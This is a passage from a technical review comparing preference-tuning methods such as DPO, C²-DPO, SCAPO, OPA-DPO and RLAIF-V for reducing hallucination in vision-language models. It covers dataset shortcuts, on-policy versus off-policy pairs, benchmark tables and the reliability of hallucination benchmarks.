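Models with a higher CPG had lower hallucination rates on Object HalBench and AMBER. CPG values were concentrated near zero for models tuned with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO. Ko and colleagues conclude that these methods leave models blind to context.

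This is related to mDPO's diagnosis, but mDPO removed the image during training, while Ko and colleagues removed a caption and kept the image. If a model can already identify a cup from the image, a caption mentioning the cup adds no information, so a CPG near zero could be harmless. The correlation with hallucination suggests that this doesn't explain every low CPG, but it can't show that low CPG causes hallucination.

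The remedy, C²-DPO, combines three losses: ordinary DPO with the caption, ordinary DPO without it, and −log σ(CPG), which rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. The second loss stops the policy from raising CPG simply by getting worse when the caption is missing.

mDPO compares the reward of a single answer under two images, whereas C²-DPO compares the preference between two answers under two contexts. Both answers in each C²-DPO margin have the same input, so Z cancels and Liu and colleagues' first objection doesn't apply.

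Ko and colleagues report that C²-DPO cut Qwen2-VL 2B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by a relative 36% at the response level and 60% at the mention level. The method also helped in experiments without images, so it may teach a model to use supplied text at least as much as to use images.

### Saying less

Brevity is harder to remove than editing traces or style, because short answers do contain fewer hallucinations, as with RLAIF-V's claim counts. If a model gets each object wrong with probability 5%, independently of the others, a description of 12 objects has a 46% chance of containing at least one error, and a description of six has a 26% chance. The error rate per mentioned object is 5% in both cases, but it would also fall if the model left out the objects it was least sure about.

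Long and colleagues found this shortcut in on-policy reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common on-policy algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a scoring rule rates them. Training raises the probability of every token in answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of every token in answers that score below it. For example, a long description might mention five objects that are in the image and a fork that isn't, while a short one mentions only two objects, both correct. If the short one scores higher, training makes the model less likely to mention the five correct objects as well as the fork.

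To measure both accuracy and detail, they define a caption score:

$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2(1-h)\,k}{(1-h)+k}$$

Here h is the hallucination rate and k is the share of the objects in the image that the caption covers. If h is the mention-level rate and only the table, bowl and cup count, "A dining table" scores 0.50 (h = 0, k = 1/3) and the caption with the fork scores 0.67 (h = 1/3, k = 2/3). Inventing one object lowers this score less than leaving out two real ones.

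All the methods in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. OPA-DPO is a variant of DPO that trains on corrected versions of the model's own answers, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The COCO column uses new, more complete labels made by Long and colleagues.

| Training | Caption score, COCO images | Caption score, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 64.2 | 76.5 |
| DPO | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| mDPO | 66.5 | 76.3 |
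| SymMPO | 65.4 | 75.5 |
| OPA-DPO | 53.9 | 67.8 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 69.9 |
| DAPO | 33.3 | 61.1 |
| SCAPO | 78.7 | 82.8 |

The untuned model covered 50.5% of the labelled objects in the COCO images, with a hallucination rate of 11.8%. If GRPO didn't increase hallucination, its score of 51.4 implies that coverage fell to about 35%. The same calculation gives coverage of about 20% for DAPO and a little under 40% for OPA-DPO.

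Preference pairs can also lead to this shortcut, although they don't have to. Plain DPO had a higher caption score than the untuned model, mDPO and SymMPO, but poor accuracy on yes/no questions, so a model can avoid one shortcut and still have another problem.

### Rewarding correct details

Long and colleagues propose SCAPO, which rewards correct statements and scores each part of an answer separately. It needs labels for what is present as well as what is absent. COCO's labels don't include windows, so a model trained with them gets no reward for correctly mentioning one.

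They therefore labelled 5,000 COCO images for 160 kinds of object that the model often mentions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open vision-language model, decided whether each kind of object was present in each image, which produced 800,000 labels. People then checked 30 random labels for each kind of object, and the team revised the instructions and relabelled until a new sample contained no errors. The error rate could still be several percent, because a sample of 30 can easily miss errors that rare.

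SCAPO cuts each answer into sentences or parts of sentences and gives each part a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{hal}}) & \text{if it names an absent object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no objects} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here, n_hal is the number of invented objects, n_new is the number of correct objects mentioned for the first time, and n_rep is the number of correct objects mentioned again. The functions λ increase with the count, and the remaining symbols are fixed weights. Every token in a part gets that part's reward.

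Suppose the model writes "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup, with a fork beside the window." The first part has three correct objects and gets a positive reward. The second part gets a penalty for the fork, and this penalty also makes the correct mention of the window less likely. The penalty affects only a few words. Penalizing parts without objects discourages vague filler.

The model became more informative without hallucinating more. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the hallucination rate barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%.

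Long and colleagues also trained SCAPO with only COCO's original labels. Coverage measured against the new labels was 52.0%, slightly higher than before tuning. GRPO reduced coverage even with the more complete labels, so better labels alone don't prevent the shortcut. Scoring each part separately, or penalising empty text, must account for much of the difference.

SCAPO's labels could also help in building preference pairs, although SCAPO isn't a form of DPO. For example, a builder could keep a pair only if the chosen response mentions at least as many real objects as the rejected one.

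### Checks before and after training

A simple check is to train a classifier to pick the chosen response from the prompt and the two responses in random order, without the image, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If the classifier gets 95% right, the label can be predicted from the text alone for most pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between about 47% and 53% is compatible with guessing.

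A classifier can score above that range even when nothing is wrong with the pairs. If vision-language models often invent forks, for example, it can learn that the answer with the fork is usually the rejected one. That pattern reflects real errors by the models, but a policy that learned only this would also stop mentioning forks that are in the image. Training a second classifier with the image shows how much the image improves the score. Running DPO without images, as in the mDPO paper, tests the effect on the tuned model directly but takes more compute.

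Simple rules are also worth testing, such as always picking the shorter answer, the answer with fewer objects, or the one from the stronger model. Comparing average lengths can hide a length shortcut. If the chosen response is two words shorter in 90% of pairs and 18 words longer in the other 10%, the average difference is zero, yet "pick the shorter answer" is right 90% of the time. Matching lengths within each pair removes this shortcut. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, CLIP-DPO, that selects pairs of similar length with a large difference in quality.

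When only one side of each pair is edited, the builder can also train a reward model on the pairs and test it on a dataset where the other side is edited, as Amirloo and colleagues did. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the model learned a shortcut that reverses between the two datasets. Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because the datasets may differ in what makes a response preferred. Rewriting both sides, as in HA-DPO, can remove some traces of editing, but the builder should repeat the test afterwards.

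After DPO training, one can measure the margin on held-out pairs with the right image and again with a similar but wrong one. If the policy prefers "cup" to "fork" just as strongly when the picture shows a fork, its preference doesn't depend on the image. This test is CPG with the image changed instead of the caption. It should accompany a measure of coverage, since a model can pass it and still leave out half of what the image shows.

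## Pairs that do not match the model being trained

A model may learn little from a preference pair if it would never generate one of the answers, even when the label is right and the pair has no obvious shortcut. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this explains much of the difference between preference datasets.

They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, regardless of who wrote it. By this definition, changing "fork" to "cup" in the model's own caption may produce an on-policy answer, while a caption that a person writes from scratch is probably off-policy. The threshold has to allow for length, because a 60-token answer has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁸ even if the model gives every token a 50% chance.

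### An error the model would never make

Amirloo and colleagues argue that POVID's broken phrases, such as "landraction", are already improbable and so limit the learning signal. Yang and colleagues similarly object to injected errors, which don't come from the model itself.

Taken literally, the claim about the signal is wrong at the start of training. Every pair begins with a weight of one half, and an improbable error doesn't make the rest of the gradient small either. Where two captions diverge, the model turns a raw score z_j for each word j into a probability. The gradient of the comparison with respect to those scores is

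$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\left[\log p_w - \log p_l\right] = \mathbb{1}[j=w] - \mathbb{1}[j=l]$$

where w is the chosen word, l is the rejected word, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The words' probabilities have cancelled out. DPO pushes "cup" up and the rejected word down equally hard, whether the rejected word is "fork" or "telescope".

The effect on what the model writes is very different, though. Suppose training raises the raw score of "cup" by 1, lowers that of the rejected word by 1 and leaves the others alone:

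| Word after "a bowl and a" | Before training | After rejecting "fork" | After rejecting "telescope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| fork | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| telescope | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| all others | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The difference in log-ratios is 2 in both cases, so with β at 0.5 the margin is 1 and the weight has dropped to 0.27. By DPO's measure, the policy has learned both pairs equally well. But after training on the telescope pair, it still writes "fork" with probability 0.26, down from 0.40. Almost all of that drop comes from making "cup" more likely, which supervised training on the chosen caption would also do.

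An improbable error therefore gives plenty of signal, but little of it is useful. Some learning may still carry over through shared parameters, for instance if training the model to reject mentions of an absent telescope makes it less likely to name absent objects in general. Training on POVID's injected errors reduced hallucination considerably, so either GPT-4V often produces errors that the trained model is likely to make, or this carry-over helps.

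### A correction the model would never write

The argument about the chosen response starts from the objective behind DPO, which rewards good answers but charges a penalty for leaving the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

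If the reference model's probability of an answer approaches zero while the policy's does not, the divergence goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues conclude that no policy trained with this objective can learn such an answer.

A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so "never" is too strong, but the penalty for making a very unlikely word likely is still large. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, raising a word's probability from 0.30 to 0.50 produces a divergence of about 0.09, compared with about 3.9 for raising it from 0.0001 to 0.50.

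DPO doesn't compute this penalty, but its margin has a similar effect because it depends on ratios of probabilities. Suppose an annotator corrects "fork" to "demitasse", a small coffee cup, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.00001. If training made the word 1,000 times more likely, the model would still write it only once in a hundred times. With β at 0.5, that increase alone adds 3.45 to the margin and cuts the pair's weight to 0.03.

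With β at 0.1, the value used in both OPA-DPO (the method Yang and colleagues propose) and RLAIF-V, the same increase adds only 0.69 and the weight is still 0.33, so one odd word doesn't stop the learning. Ten such words would add 6.9 and bring the weight down to 0.001, which makes an answer in somebody else's style much harder to learn than a single correction. At the small learning rates used for DPO, the weight would more plausibly fall close to zero over many updates, although Yang and colleagues suggest that a single update can be enough.

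Yuan and colleagues showed that DPO can also widen the margin while the chosen response becomes less likely. Yang and colleagues saw this drop in their own training and found that it hurt performance, so they added an anchor like the one in mDPO.

### Human-corrected answers and sampled ones

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues tested how much the source of the answers matters. They tuned LLaVA 1.5 7B in three ways, all with the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset:

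| Chosen response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, mention level | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-corrected | the answer before correction | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% |
| human-corrected | sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% |
| sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% |

LLaVA-NeXT judged the sampled answers claim by claim, as in the main RLAIF-V experiments.

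The first two rows take their chosen responses from the same source. Using LLaVA's own mistakes as rejected responses, instead of other models' mistakes, barely changed hallucination and lowered AMBER accuracy. The last two rows differ in the chosen response, and the hallucination rate fell from 25.7% to 10.1% between them. The human-corrected answers led to worse results, even though Yu and colleagues consider them better answers with more precise labels.

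They argue that the human-corrected answers introduce shallow patterns that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, so the policy learns style instead of accuracy. They also note that the public RLHF-V dataset contains no answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Of the original answers, 38.7% came from Muffin, 28.8% from LLaVA 1.0, and the rest from three other models.

One way to compare the models' weaknesses is to correlate their scores on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. LLaVA 1.5's scores had a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's. This is thin evidence, since each type has only 12 questions and a low score on counting questions doesn't show which counting mistakes a model makes.

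Under the KL argument, LLaVA may instead have had trouble learning the human-corrected answers because it would rarely write them itself. Reading the tuned model's answers could help distinguish the two explanations. Their style should have moved towards the annotators' if the model had learned a shortcut, and stayed much the same if the corrections were too improbable to learn. Yu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

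A simpler problem is that the human-corrected answer in the middle row no longer corrects the rejected one. For example, a person corrected Muffin's caption, and the experiment pairs the corrected caption with a different one by LLaVA. The two can differ in every sentence, which means much less of the gradient cancels than in an ordinary RLHF-V pair. This could explain why using LLaVA's own mistakes helped so little.

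Off-policy pairs can still reduce hallucination. Training on human-corrected pairs cut LLaVA's hallucination rate from 54.5% to 28.5%, even though none of the rejected answers came from the model being trained.

### OPA-DPO: making the corrections familiar first

Yang and colleagues want to keep expert corrections but make them on-policy. Their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), first trains the model to write the corrected answers and only then applies DPO:

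1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V data.
2. GPT-4V checks each sentence against the image and a reference answer, which is the preferred response from the RLAIF-V data. It rates how serious each hallucination is, decides whether the model misread the image or made a language error, and revises false sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised training on the reference and revised answers makes both more likely. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
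4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, with a frozen copy of it as the reference model. The reference and revised answers are chosen responses, and LLaVA's original answer is the rejected one.

The new reference model matters because the margin includes only changes made after fine-tuning. Suppose the third step raises the probability of "demitasse" from 0.00001 to 0.05. This 5,000-fold increase adds nothing to the margin because the new reference model also assigns the word a probability of 0.05. DPO can then raise it to 0.50 with only another tenfold increase.

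The DPO step also includes anchors and image pairs like mDPO's, with 30% of the pixels masked in the altered image. Without the image pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Without the anchors, the figure was 6.7%.

Yang and colleagues first checked whether DPO had learned the corrections, using 200 heavily revised answers. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the model's average log-probability per token, while OPA-DPO raised it significantly. They also measured the average KL divergence at each token:

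| Comparison, 7-billion-parameter model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| DPO alone, from the original model | 0.039 |
| Fine-tuning alone, from the original model | 0.276 |
| OPA-DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 0.025 |
| OPA-DPO, from the original model | 0.371 |

DPO changes the model only slightly wherever it starts, and most of the change comes from supervised fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if the penalty limited how far DPO could change the model. However, the supervised step also used a starting learning rate 20 times higher than the OPA-DPO step, so the divergence figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the penalty and how much from smaller updates. Running plain DPO with a higher learning rate or a smaller β would help to separate the two effects.

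The benchmark results make a better case for combining the two steps:

| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

All figures are the share of answers with a hallucination. Fine-tuning alone accounts for much of the reduction, and two useful steps would normally reduce hallucinations more than one. Comparing DPO with and without fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective.

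As a rough check, suppose each step cuts the hallucination rate by the same proportion with or without the other. The combined rates would then be 15.1%, 11.6%, 18.5% and 20.1%, reading across the table. The actual rates are lower in three of the four cases, and clearly lower for the larger model. Fine-tuning seems to make DPO more effective, but by less than the halving of hallucination rates that Yang and colleagues emphasise.

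OPA-DPO also makes responses less detailed. The smaller model's coverage on AMBER rose from 51.6% to 52.8% with fine-tuning, then fell to 47.9% after DPO. On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often. Yang and colleagues describe the tuned models as slightly conservative, and Long and colleagues later found a larger loss of detail when they used the method on Qwen2.5-VL.

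OPA-DPO does not clearly outperform RLAIF-V. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was three points higher than OPA-DPO's, but Yu and colleagues had reported a lower rate for RLAIF-V that would put it ahead. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 38% against 45%. OPA-DPO needed 4,800 examples, compared with RLAIF-V's 16,000, but its reference answers came from RLAIF-V's data.

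### A second test with the RLHF-V data

A later experiment by Li and colleagues in IRIS provides a check on OPA-DPO's explanation. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B for two preference rounds on either the fixed human pairs from RLHF-V or pairs that the model generated and scored itself. They ran both versions with and without prior supervised training on the RLHF-V data.

| Pairs | Object HalBench, no prior fine-tuning | Object HalBench, with fine-tuning | AMBER, no prior fine-tuning | AMBER, with fine-tuning |
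|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-corrected | 27.3% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Self-generated | 18.3% | 8.6% | 14.4% | 11.3% |

Self-generated pairs did better in every comparison, which agrees with the RLAIF-V experiment. Fine-tuning also helped, but it helped the self-generated pairs at least as much as the human ones. If it worked mainly by making unfamiliar corrections learnable, the human pairs should have gained more, since self-generated answers are already on-policy. Perhaps fine-tuning simply gives DPO a better model to start from. However, IRIS scores its own answers in the first round using the change in the model's probabilities during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may also have helped the self-generated pairs by improving their labels.

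### Sampling new answers during training

In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt during training and a judge picks the better one. Both answers therefore stay on-policy as the model changes, whereas RLAIF-V generates new answers only at the start of each round. Amirloo and colleagues compared online DPO with ordinary (offline) DPO on LLaVA 1.6 7B, using LLaVA 1.6 34B as the judge.

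They also tried mixed DPO, which uses a pair from the existing dataset half the time and a newly sampled pair otherwise. The online runs used the images and prompts from POVID and RLHF-V, but not their answers.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| POVID, offline | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
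| POVID, online | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45 |
| POVID, mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.53 |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 | 67.82 |

With POVID's prompts, the offline pairs reduced hallucination more and also raised recall, while online sampling gave better open-ended answers on LLaVA-Bench. Mixed DPO kept most of both benefits. POVID's chosen responses come from data that LLaVA had already trained on, so the model should find them fairly probable even though it didn't write them. They count as on-policy under Yang and colleagues' definition.

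With RLHF-V's prompts, online DPO matched or beat offline DPO on every measure in the table. Much of this advantage came from doing less damage, since offline training lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by ten points and online training lowered it by one. The ten-point drop is also evidence that a model can learn from off-policy answers, although part of what this model learned made its answers less useful.

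On-policy answers aren't enough if the judge is weak. When Amirloo and colleagues had LLaVA 1.6 7B judge its own answers to POVID's prompts, the MMHal-Bench-V score was 2.72, no better than the untuned model's. With the larger judge, the score was 2.94. Like any ranking method, online DPO also can't correct a mistake that both answers share.

### Pairs made for another model

Pairs built from one model's answers can also work for training other models, so developers may not need a new dataset for each one. Yu and colleagues took the pairs from the first round of training OmniLMM 12B, which had written and judged all the answers itself, and used them to tune LLaVA 1.5 7B and 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2. Hallucination fell in these models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM.

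This is good evidence that pairs can transfer between models, but the models may not have been very different. OmniLMM's scores across the MMHal-Bench question types correlate at 0.81 with LLaVA 1.5's, compared with roughly −0.1 for the two main sources of the RLHF-V data. The MiniCPM-V models come from the same developer as OmniLMM. LLaVA 1.5 7B also initially hallucinated far more than OmniLMM, so it had much more room to improve.

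Yu and colleagues found that adding off-policy pairs from HA-DPO or RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's data reduced hallucination more than using RLAIF-V's data alone.

Other results from Amirloo and colleagues suggest that using a capable outside model to write the chosen responses is neither necessary nor especially harmful. They took chosen responses from either GPT-4V or the older LLaVA 1.5 7B, then had GPT-4 add errors to create the rejected ones. The LLaVA-Bench score was 86.8 with GPT-4V's answers and 88.6 with LLaVA 1.5's. The MMHal-Bench-V scores were almost identical, at 3.02 and 3.01.

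The older LLaVA model is weaker than GPT-4V, but its answers are probably closer to what LLaVA 1.6 would write, which may have made up for their lower quality. In this experiment, the two answers in each pair also shared most of their wording, whichever model wrote the original. That could be why GPT-4V's answers did little harm here, while human-corrected answers did poorly when paired with unrelated answers from LLaVA.

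In the transfer test, Yu and colleagues didn't also train LLaVA 1.5 on an equal number of pairs made from its own answers, with the same prompts and OmniLMM as the judge. The test therefore shows that borrowed pairs help, but not how much better the model's own pairs would have been.

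## The methods compared on equal terms

A fair comparison of preference datasets would tune the same model on the same number of pairs from each dataset, with the same loss, and test it on the same benchmarks. Papers that introduce a new dataset seldom do this, because each team chooses its own base model. In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues compare several of the tuned models. The table shows the response-level hallucination rates of these models and their base models on Object HalBench.

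| Tuned model | Base model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 39.9% |
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat 10B | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| RLHF-V | Muffin 13B | 50.5% | 12.2% |

RLHF-V has by far the lowest rate, but its base model is nearly twice the size of LLaVA 1.5 7B, and its training included ordinary image questions as well as preference pairs. HA-DPO lowered the rate slightly more than Silkie did (14.6 versus 13.3 percentage points), but Silkie's final rate is much lower because its base model, Qwen-VL-Chat, started with a lower rate.

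Different research groups also get different scores for the same method. Zhou and colleagues reported a response-level rate of 31.8% for POVID, Liu and colleagues measured 35.9% in the SymMPO study, and the table lists 48.1%. The groups may have used different prompts and different ways of detecting objects in the text. This 16-point range is wider than the gap between HA-DPO and Silkie.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), which proposes another variant of DPO, therefore lists RLAIF-V's results for reference only. Its direct comparison covers only a few losses, including DPO and mDPO.

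### Five thousand pairs from each dataset

Amirloo and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They tuned LLaVA 1.6 7B with plain DPO separately on 5,000 random pairs from each of VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They searched over learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and values of β, and reported the best result for each method.

| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
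|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| POVID | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.68 |

RLHF-V's human corrections did the most to reduce hallucination on MMHal-Bench-V. The tuned model scored 3.35, higher than the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 (3.18) and close to the 34-billion-parameter version (3.46). But the model became less useful, losing almost nine points on LLaVA-Bench and four on MM-Vet. It also mentioned fewer of the objects in an image. One would expect this if the corrections mostly remove false statements and seldom add missing details.

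POVID's pairs raised POPE accuracy and recall, with a smaller improvement on MMHal-Bench-V. As the masking experiments suggested, the higher recall may come mainly from the chosen responses.

VLFeedback's pairs improved MMHal-Bench-V and LLaVA-Bench modestly and left POPE and recall almost unchanged.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, the untuned model's LLaVA-Bench score is 78.96 instead of 80.85. If two measurements of one model can differ by 1.9 points, POVID's gain of 1.0 and VLFeedback's gain of 2.3 could be mostly noise. RLHF-V's loss of 8.8 is much harder to explain as noise. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would show how reliable the smaller differences are.

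### What the full datasets add

The same team also trained on each dataset in full:

| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback (80,000) | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |
| POVID (17,000) | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| RLHF-V (5,700) | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |

Using 16 times as much VLFeedback data raised the LLaVA-Bench score, GPT-4's rating of helpfulness, from 83.10 to 90.55, above the untuned 34-billion-parameter model's 88.35. The answers were no more accurate on MMHal-Bench-V, and POPE accuracy fell by more than four points.

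Amirloo and colleagues compare the gain in helpfulness to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. The gain could also arise because the tuned model may have learned to write in a way that GPT models rate highly. GPT-4V ranked VLFeedback's answers and wrote many of the best-rated ones, and GPT-4 scores LLaVA-Bench.

Every dataset lowered the MM-Vet score, whether used in full or cut to 5,000 pairs, but Zhou and colleagues had found that all the preference datasets they tested with LLaVA-1.5 raised it. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the pairs lack the specialised knowledge needed to improve a stronger model on this benchmark.

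The choice of loss matters too. Training on all of POVID with IPO, an alternative to the DPO loss, gave 82.34 on LLaVA-Bench and 43.99 on MM-Vet. A third loss, SLiC, gave 81.99 and 41.51. So the drop in helpfulness with the full POVID dataset does not come only from its pairs.

This also limits what the comparison shows about RLHF-V, whose developers designed dense DPO for their corrections. But plain DPO worked almost as well in their own tests, so dense DPO probably wouldn't have prevented most of the loss in helpfulness.

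### Changing one part of the pair at a time

The three datasets differ in their prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses, so comparing them can't show which part matters. Amirloo and colleagues therefore started from 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and changed the parts separately.

They first kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones. GPT-4 received the prompt and the chosen response, but not the image, and added plausible errors to the response. One example they gave it changes the title of a quilting book to that of an invented sewing book. They told GPT-4 that a person reading only the edited response should not be able to tell that it is wrong.

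They then switched to prompts that LLaVA had already seen in supervised training. With those prompts, they also tried taking the chosen responses only from GPT-4V or only from LLaVA 1.5 7B, which is weaker than the model they were tuning.

| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked VLFeedback pairs | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
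| GPT-4's errors as rejected responses | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 | 68.66 |
| The same, with familiar prompts | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 | 70.44 |
| Familiar prompts, chosen responses from GPT-4V | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 | 69.08 |
| Familiar prompts, chosen responses from LLaVA 1.5 | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 | 70.13 |

The first two rows most directly compare ways to make a rejected response. Replacing a lower-ranked answer with an edited copy of the chosen one raised the MMHal-Bench-V score by 0.33 and the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.5 points, but lowered the MM-Vet score by more than five points. The edited pairs nearly matched RLHF-V on MMHal-Bench-V without RLHF-V's loss of helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench.

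Unlike ranked pairs, the edited pairs contain responses that share most of their wording and don't come from two models with different styles. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Another experiment could do so by having a single model write both answers independently, as in RLAIF-V, and comparing the results with those from edited pairs based on the same chosen responses.

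Switching to familiar prompts lowered the MMHal-Bench-V score from 3.33 to 2.96. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that longer answers may explain the drop, because recall also rose. The 0.37-point drop is almost as large as RLHF-V's 0.42-point lead over POVID in the 5,000-pair comparison. POVID uses LLaVA's training prompts and RLHF-V mostly doesn't, so much of that lead could come from RLHF-V's prompts and images rather than from human correction.

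The reinforcement learning experiments also suggest that prompts matter. In one run, the policy answered POVID's prompts and learned from a reward model trained on VLFeedback. It scored 87.54 on POPE, 80.17 on LLaVA-Bench and 40.51 on MM-Vet. These scores are much closer to those of DPO on the full POVID dataset than to those of DPO on VLFeedback, even though the training never used POVID's answers. Recall is an exception, at 67.19 compared with 73.48 for DPO on POVID.

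In the last two rows, chosen responses from the weaker LLaVA model worked at least as well as those from GPT-4V. By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that higher-quality chosen responses consistently improve results.

The two findings are compatible. GPT-4V had ranked each LLaVA response best among the answers to its prompt, so they were probably good answers from a weak model. The quality of the response is what matters, and a response can be good without coming from a strong model.

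### Other matched tests and mixtures

Li and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Qwen-VL-Chat using two datasets. One was the 1,400 pairs in the original RLHF-V dataset. For the other, they took 1,400 random prompts from VLFeedback and paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with the lowest-rated one. They trained on each set for 1,000 steps.

Training on RLHF-V's pairs reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and the cognition part of MME. Training on VLFeedback's pairs raised scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME, and left scores on MMHal-Bench and MME cognition about the same. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to RLHF-V's narrow range of tasks.

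This agrees with the 5,000-pair comparison, although the base model and most of the benchmarks are different. Human correction did more to reduce hallucination, and AI ranking did more to improve general ability. However, if the batch size was 256, as in the main Silkie experiments, the model would have seen each pair about 180 times in 1,000 steps. This repetition could explain some of the damage from RLHF-V's pairs, though VLFeedback's pairs did not cause the same harm.

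Neither comparison includes RLAIF-V. Its pairs did better than VLFeedback's and RLHF-V's in Yu and colleagues' own controlled tests, but those tests measured only hallucination, so they can't show whether RLAIF-V avoids the loss of helpfulness seen with RLHF-V.

Developers can combine different kinds of pairs. Adding pairs from HA-DPO or RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's data reduced hallucination further, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other.

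The added pairs might help because they cover different mistakes, or just because they make the training set larger. Adding an equal number of new RLAIF-V pairs instead would help distinguish these explanations. Measuring helpfulness would also be useful, since RLHF-V's pairs could bring their side effects into the mixture.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models scored between 86% and 88% on POPE, even when scores on other benchmarks improved. They looked at 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the answer key was incorrect or debatable for about 20. For instance, whether a picture contains a car can depend on whether a truck counts as a car.

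If the same proportion holds for the model trained on 5,000 POVID pairs, about 2.4 of the 11.8 percentage points it lost were questionable, which is more than it gained over the untuned model. Every model faces the same questions, so bad labels don't necessarily change the models' ranking, but they make small differences hard to interpret.

The judge in MMHal-Bench is a text-only version of GPT-4 that relies on a reference answer and a short list of objects, so it can mark a correct detail as a hallucination. For a question about how many people are in a picture, the reference answer is four. A tuned model answered that there were four people (a man, a woman and two children), and the judge marked this as a hallucination. In another case, the judge missed a false claim about a side view of a backpack.

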